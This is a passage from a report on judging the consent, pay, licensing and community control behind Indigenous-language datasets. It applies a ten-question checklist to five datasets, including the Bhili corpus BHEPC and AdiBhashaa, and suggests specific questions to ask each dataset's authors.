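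Speakers should also be able to judge the output. Zhao and colleagues held four workshops with 22 public-school educators on the Hawaiian island of Oʻahu, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. The educators wanted tools that would identify an answer's sources, show whether it reflected Western or Native Hawaiian accounts, and flag problems. They also wanted to trace the genealogy of the knowledge, meaning whom it had come from, which an ordinary list of web links doesn't show. The study's participants were a select group, so its designs may not suit Jhabua. Its proposal that communities check AI output together is still useful, because a teacher working alone may have no time to check and may miss what an elder would notice.

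For Bhili, a paid panel of teachers, elders and people who speak little Hindi could test the service twice a year on tasks they choose, and present the results to village assemblies. The ministry would have to answer the panel's findings by a fixed date. Assemblies could make further recordings conditional on that answer and on the ministry having delivered what it promised in return for earlier ones.

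## Judging a published dataset from its documentation

Many people who judge a dataset never meet the speakers who made it. A reviewer has the paper, a funder has a final report, and a teacher in Jhabua may have only the dataset's download page. None of these documents can show whether a translator felt free to refuse, but together they usually show what the team still needs to explain.

### What the standard forms ask

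Researchers who submit papers to the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for language technology, fill in a Responsible NLP checklist (NLP stands for natural language processing). The organisers added it to the submission process in 2022 and based it largely on a form from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, as NAACL 2022's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* explains. For translators, speakers and other participants, it asks whether the paper:

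- gives their instructions in full, including any warning of risks;
- explains how the team recruited and paid them, and discusses whether the pay was adequate where they live;
- discusses how the team obtained consent, for example whether it told people how it would use the data;
- reports that an ethics board approved the work or declared it exempt;
- describes their basic demographics and location.

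Another question on the Responsible NLP Checklist covers the licence. ACL accepts a "no" if the researchers justify it, so a completed checklist may still not show what people were paid. Reviewers have always seen the answers. Since EMNLP 2025, other readers have also been able to see them, because each accepted paper includes its completed checklist as an appendix, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). Organisers can reject a paper outright for misleading answers.

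EACL 2023's *Ethics Review Questions* includes a question for reviewers about how the team decided that the pay was fair. Simply stating that the pay was fair doesn't answer it.

Two other forms describe the dataset itself. A datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed, is a long questionnaire that covers a dataset from its purpose to its maintenance. Its questions on pay, consent, ethics review and licensing overlap with the ACL checklist, but it also includes a question on whether people can revoke their consent. A data statement, which Bender and Friedman proposed in 2018, mainly describes whose language the dataset contains. A developer in Rajasthan would learn from a data statement for BHEPC that its "Bhili" is the Bhili of Jhabua.

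All three forms treat consent as something individuals give. A team could answer every ACL question about participants by describing ten translators' contracts, without speaking to anyone else in the community. None of the forms includes a question about which body agreed on behalf of a people, whether it could have refused, or who will decide on later uses.

### What communities' own rules add

McMillan-Major (2023) approached this gap by collecting existing ethical guidelines and licences that cover Indigenous and Deaf communities on several continents, most of them written by the communities. The work was a doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, *Language Dataset Documentation Design*. McMillan-Major labelled each sentence in the documents with the value it expressed, using labels from the International Society of Ethnobiology's code of ethics and revising them to fit the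 communities' documents where necessary.

One new label covered ownership and permission, which the ethnobiologists' code had treated too narrowly. Some communities allowed reuse only for research, and others only for education. One generally ruled out commercial use, while another allowed it with permission and a return to the community. A form that offers only "open" or "restricted" can't record these differences.

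McMillan-Major also added "free" to the label for consent, meaning that consent is given voluntarily, which made the full label "Free Prior Informed Educated Consent". The label keeps the code's word "educated", which suggests more effort than "informed" to make sure that people understand. In these documents, consent may involve a collective process, continues throughout the research and includes the right to say no. Some rules also bind later users. For example, one sign-language guideline forbids users from ever linking a clip to the signer's name, even if the anonymisation has failed.

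According to the Deaf communities' documents, the forms' demographic questions are a problem because a video of someone signing can't be separated from the signer's identity, and Deaf communities are often close-knit. A voice recording in a language with six speakers has the same problem, since an age and a village would be enough to identify someone. In such cases, a reader should accept broad demographic ranges or no demographic details at all.

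McMillan-Major combined these findings with a revised data statement and parts of the datasheet into a toolkit called C3DAR. Communities and researchers work through it together while they plan a dataset, so they can still change the answers. Cooper and colleagues likewise advise researchers to pay attention to how they work with a community as well as to the finished product. But C3DAR is based on written rules, and McMillan-Major held only preliminary discussions with a few experts, leaving a proper user study for later. The dissertation therefore can't show whether the toolkit gets communities better terms.

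### How often papers report these details

No audit appears to have counted how often papers on Indigenous languages report consent or pay. The closest is *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), which covers 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers from ACL conferences and journals between 2018 and 2025. Annotation here means any work in which people label, write or judge text for a study.

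| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the team recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers often left out pay as well. The low figure for language proficiency is particularly worrying for tribal languages, because few reviewers could spot bad Bhili themselves.

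A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted these details from the papers. On a test set of 72 tasks, 79.9% of its answers matched those that human experts had settled on, which is about as often as two people working separately agreed with each other. The percentages are therefore a reasonable guide to the field, but the details extracted from any single paper could easily be wrong. The percentages may be too high, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues found the papers by searching for words such as "human evaluation", and papers that highlight human evaluation may describe it better.

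Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021, rose slightly in 2022 when ACL introduced its checklist, and then improved more slowly. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. The audit ends in the year ACL began publishing the completed forms, so it provides little evidence on whether publishing them makes researchers answer more carefully.

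The audit doesn't record which language each task concerned, and consent is not one of its seven main headings. It also leaves out LREC, a conference devoted to language resources. Running the model over 1,995 candidate papers cost €8,300, about €4 each, so running it over 200 papers on Indigenous languages to fill the gap would cost roughly €830. People would also need to check the results.

### Ten questions for any dataset

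The questions below add collective authority and later control to what the standard forms ask.

| Question | Adequate answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who agreed for the community? | A named body, the date, how it decided and whom it doesn't represent | Thanks to a ministry, or to "the community" |
| 2. What did speakers consent to? | A list of uses, including AI training, with the form or script attached | "We obtained consent" |
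| 3. Can they withdraw? | A contact, and what the team will and can't delete | A promise to consider it later |
| 4. Who did the work, and who recruited them? | Numbers for each role, and the variety they speak | Totals that differ within the paper |
| 5. What did they earn, and for how many hours? | An amount, the measured time and a local standard | "Fair" or "competitive" pay |
| 6. Did an ethics board review the work? | The board's name, or the reason for an exemption | Only "the highest ethical standards" |
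| 7. Who may use the data? | A named licence or full terms, the same everywhere | "Public" in one place, "on request" in another |
| 8. Who decides on new uses? | Named people or posts, and the community's share of the votes | "Co-governed", with no procedure |
| 9. Who removed private or restricted material? | Speakers first, then those entitled to hear it | Only an automatic filter |
| 10. What has the community received? | Copies, tools or money, with dates | Benefits that are all in the future |

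*Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) points out that ethics review is standard practice for research on human subjects. But some universities treat paid translation as work rather than a study of the translators, so a team may have had no study to submit for review. A sentence in the documentation explaining this would be enough for question 6.

### Five datasets compared

The next table applies the questions to five datasets, with question 5 split into pay and time. It is based on the five papers and AdiBhashaa's dataset page. "Vague" means stated without detail.

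| Item | BHEPC | AdiBhashaa | ELR-1000 | Oral to Web | Vavanagi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Community's agreement | Not stated | Vague | Not in main text | Vague | Stated |
| 2. Terms of consent | Vague | Not stated | Vague | Vague | Not stated |
| 3. Withdrawal | Not stated | Not stated | Not in main text | Not stated, left for later | Not stated |
| 4. Workers and recruitment | Vague | Vague | Stated | Stated, but totals differ | Stated |
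| 5a. Amount paid | Vague | Not stated | Stated | Not stated | Stated |
| 5b. Time worked | Stated | Not stated | Not in main text | Stated | Not stated |
| 6. Ethics review | Not stated | Not stated | Not in main text | Not stated | Not stated |
| 7. Licence or terms | Vague | Stated on dataset page | Stated | Vague | Not stated |
| 8. Who decides on new uses | Not stated | Vague | Not in main text | Not stated, left for later | Vague |
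| 9. Removal of material | Stated | Vague | Vague | Vague | Vague |
| 10. Return to community | Not stated | Vague | Not in main text | Stated | Stated |

"Not stated" means that the documents don't mention a practice, which doesn't prove that the team did anything wrong. A team may have held a village assembly and left it out to save space. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* make an ethics section optional, and AdiBhashaa's short paper appeared with a different publisher. Other documents may fill some gaps. The conference entry for Singh and colleagues' paper lists a separate checklist file, ELR-1000 has a code repository, and "Oral to Web" has its own website. A reader should check these before telling a team that something is missing.

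None of the five gives both pay and hours worked, so readers can't calculate an hourly rate from any of them. BHEPC gives only the hours, while ELR-1000 and Vavanagi give only the pay.

A funder should decide beforehand which answers are essential, rather than add up the marks. For folklore or songs, the minimum seems to be answers to the first three questions and question 8. Datasets with the same total can differ in who controls them. Kunilovskaya and colleagues score each task by the share of applicable details that it reports. Applied to the 11 rows here, with vague statements counted as reported, that method gives BHEPC, AdiBhashaa and Vavanagi six each, even though Hula speakers started and run Vavanagi and researchers control BHEPC.

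The Vavanagi paper does not discuss consent. This is less worrying than it would be from an outside team, because the translators belong to the group that set up Vavanagi. But two of the paper's three authors work at the University of Melbourne, and the team surveyed eight translators about how easy the platform was to use. Some universities would count that survey as research on human subjects. The data also sit in Firebase, a commercial cloud database. The description "community-governed" would be more informative if Olewale and colleagues explained who holds the main account and who could replace that person.

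Under the heading "Data sovereignty" in "Oral to Web", Rashid reports that a government platform hosts the data for the benefit of the communities and the public. Despite the heading, this arrangement gives the communities no power over the data. The corpus has no access restrictions, but the paper names no licence, so a company can download the recordings without knowing whether it may train a product on them. The project did give something back, including fonts and a keyboard for all the scripts its languages use.

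ELR-1000 shows why a claim of "informed consent" needs detail even when a team seems to have taken care. Joshi and colleagues explained to the women taking part that the project aimed to preserve traditional recipes, and they report being open about how they would use the data. They then tested six AI models on some of the recipes. The women may have known this, but the description of the training doesn't mention AI. The coordinators who explained the project also recruited the women and approved their work for payment, so a woman with doubts might have found it awkward to raise them.

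### BHEPC's pay and access

BHEPC's ethics statement describes the translators' pay as "aligned with prevailing government standards". This is better than "fair" alone because it names a kind of standard, but it could refer to the minimum wage or to a ministry's pay scale for contract staff, which may differ widely. If Singh and colleagues named the scale and grade, a reader could look up the salary and compare it with the reported hours. If a team with few employees doesn't want to reveal what each one earned, it could publish the lowest hourly rate instead.

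The paper describes access to the corpus in three different ways. An appendix calls it publicly available, the availability statement offers it on request for "academic and non-commercial purposes", and the ethics statement limits it "solely" to academic research. The ethics statement is the strictest and would exclude a schoolteacher's free reading app. "Publicly available" may be loose wording for a corpus that outsiders can request, or it may be left over from an earlier plan. A reader can test access by sending a request and noting who replies, how long it takes and what reasons they give.

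Singh and colleagues leave a smaller gap in describing their source text. They give the licences for their main Hindi source, the Bharat collection, but describe the rest as publicly available government documents. A textbook can be free to read online and still be under copyright, so they should name the licence or permission for each source.

### AdiBhashaa's "open" and "co-governed" data

The AdiBhashaa paper calls its corpora open but names no licence. The dataset page shows that Singh and Kumar released the data under CC BY-NC-SA, a non-commercial, share-alike licence, and that users must log in and agree to share their contact details. A critic who had read only the paper would have wrongly accused the team of leaving out the licence. "Open" is still too strong a word, because the licence bars commercial use, even by a Bhili speaker's own small company.

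The page offers about 20,565 Bhili sentence pairs, and its two authors also worked on BHEPC, but neither paper explains whether the two collections overlap. If all of these pairs came from BHEPC, anyone with an account could download the equivalent of nearly a fifth of a corpus that the team restricts because of cultural sensitivity. If none did, the same researchers have applied two different policies to one language, perhaps for good reasons.

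"Co-governed" is harder to check. Singh and Kumar use the word when describing possible future uses, such as translation for health workers, that they are discussing with "local stakeholders". They write that each use relies on data "whose collection and use are co-governed with the communities concerned". They may be describing how they already run the corpus or what the future tools would need. The second seems more likely, because the licence already lets anyone who follows its terms use the data without asking a community. Community bodies could still share decisions about new recordings and commercial requests, and they may have helped choose the licence.

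### What to ask the authors

A short, specific request is more likely to get an answer than a general complaint about ethics. The most useful questions for these five teams are:

- **BHEPC:** Which pay standard did you use, and what did the lowest-paid translator earn an hour? Who decides on requests for the corpus, and how many have they refused?
- **AdiBhashaa:** Which community bodies share decisions with you, and did they approve the licence? What did translators earn, and what did they agree to?
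- **ELR-1000:** Did you tell the women that you would test AI models on their recipes? How long did a typical recipe take?
- **Oral to Web:** May companies train models on the recordings? How can a speaker have a name or recording removed?
- **Vavanagi:** What may the university do with the corpus, and how did the translators agree to that?

The person asking should request documents that don't expose anyone, such as a blank consent form, a payroll summary without names or the minutes of an assembly. These are better evidence than a longer statement from the team. A funder can also ask an independent Bhili speaker to talk to a few translators in private, because wages can arrive three months late even when the consent form is perfect.

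How much pressure someone can put on a dataset's team depends on their role. Under ACL Rolling Review's guidelines, a missing ethics section doesn't justify a full ethics review, but a reviewer can flag a specific concern, such as sacred songs released without any sign of the singers' permission. A funder can withhold the last payment until the team answers. A community member has less leverage and may get no reply from a university abroad, so every dataset page should name someone who must answer speakers in their own language. If a team doesn't reply to anyone, its claim should be treated as unsupported, and a funder should not pay for more recordings based on it.
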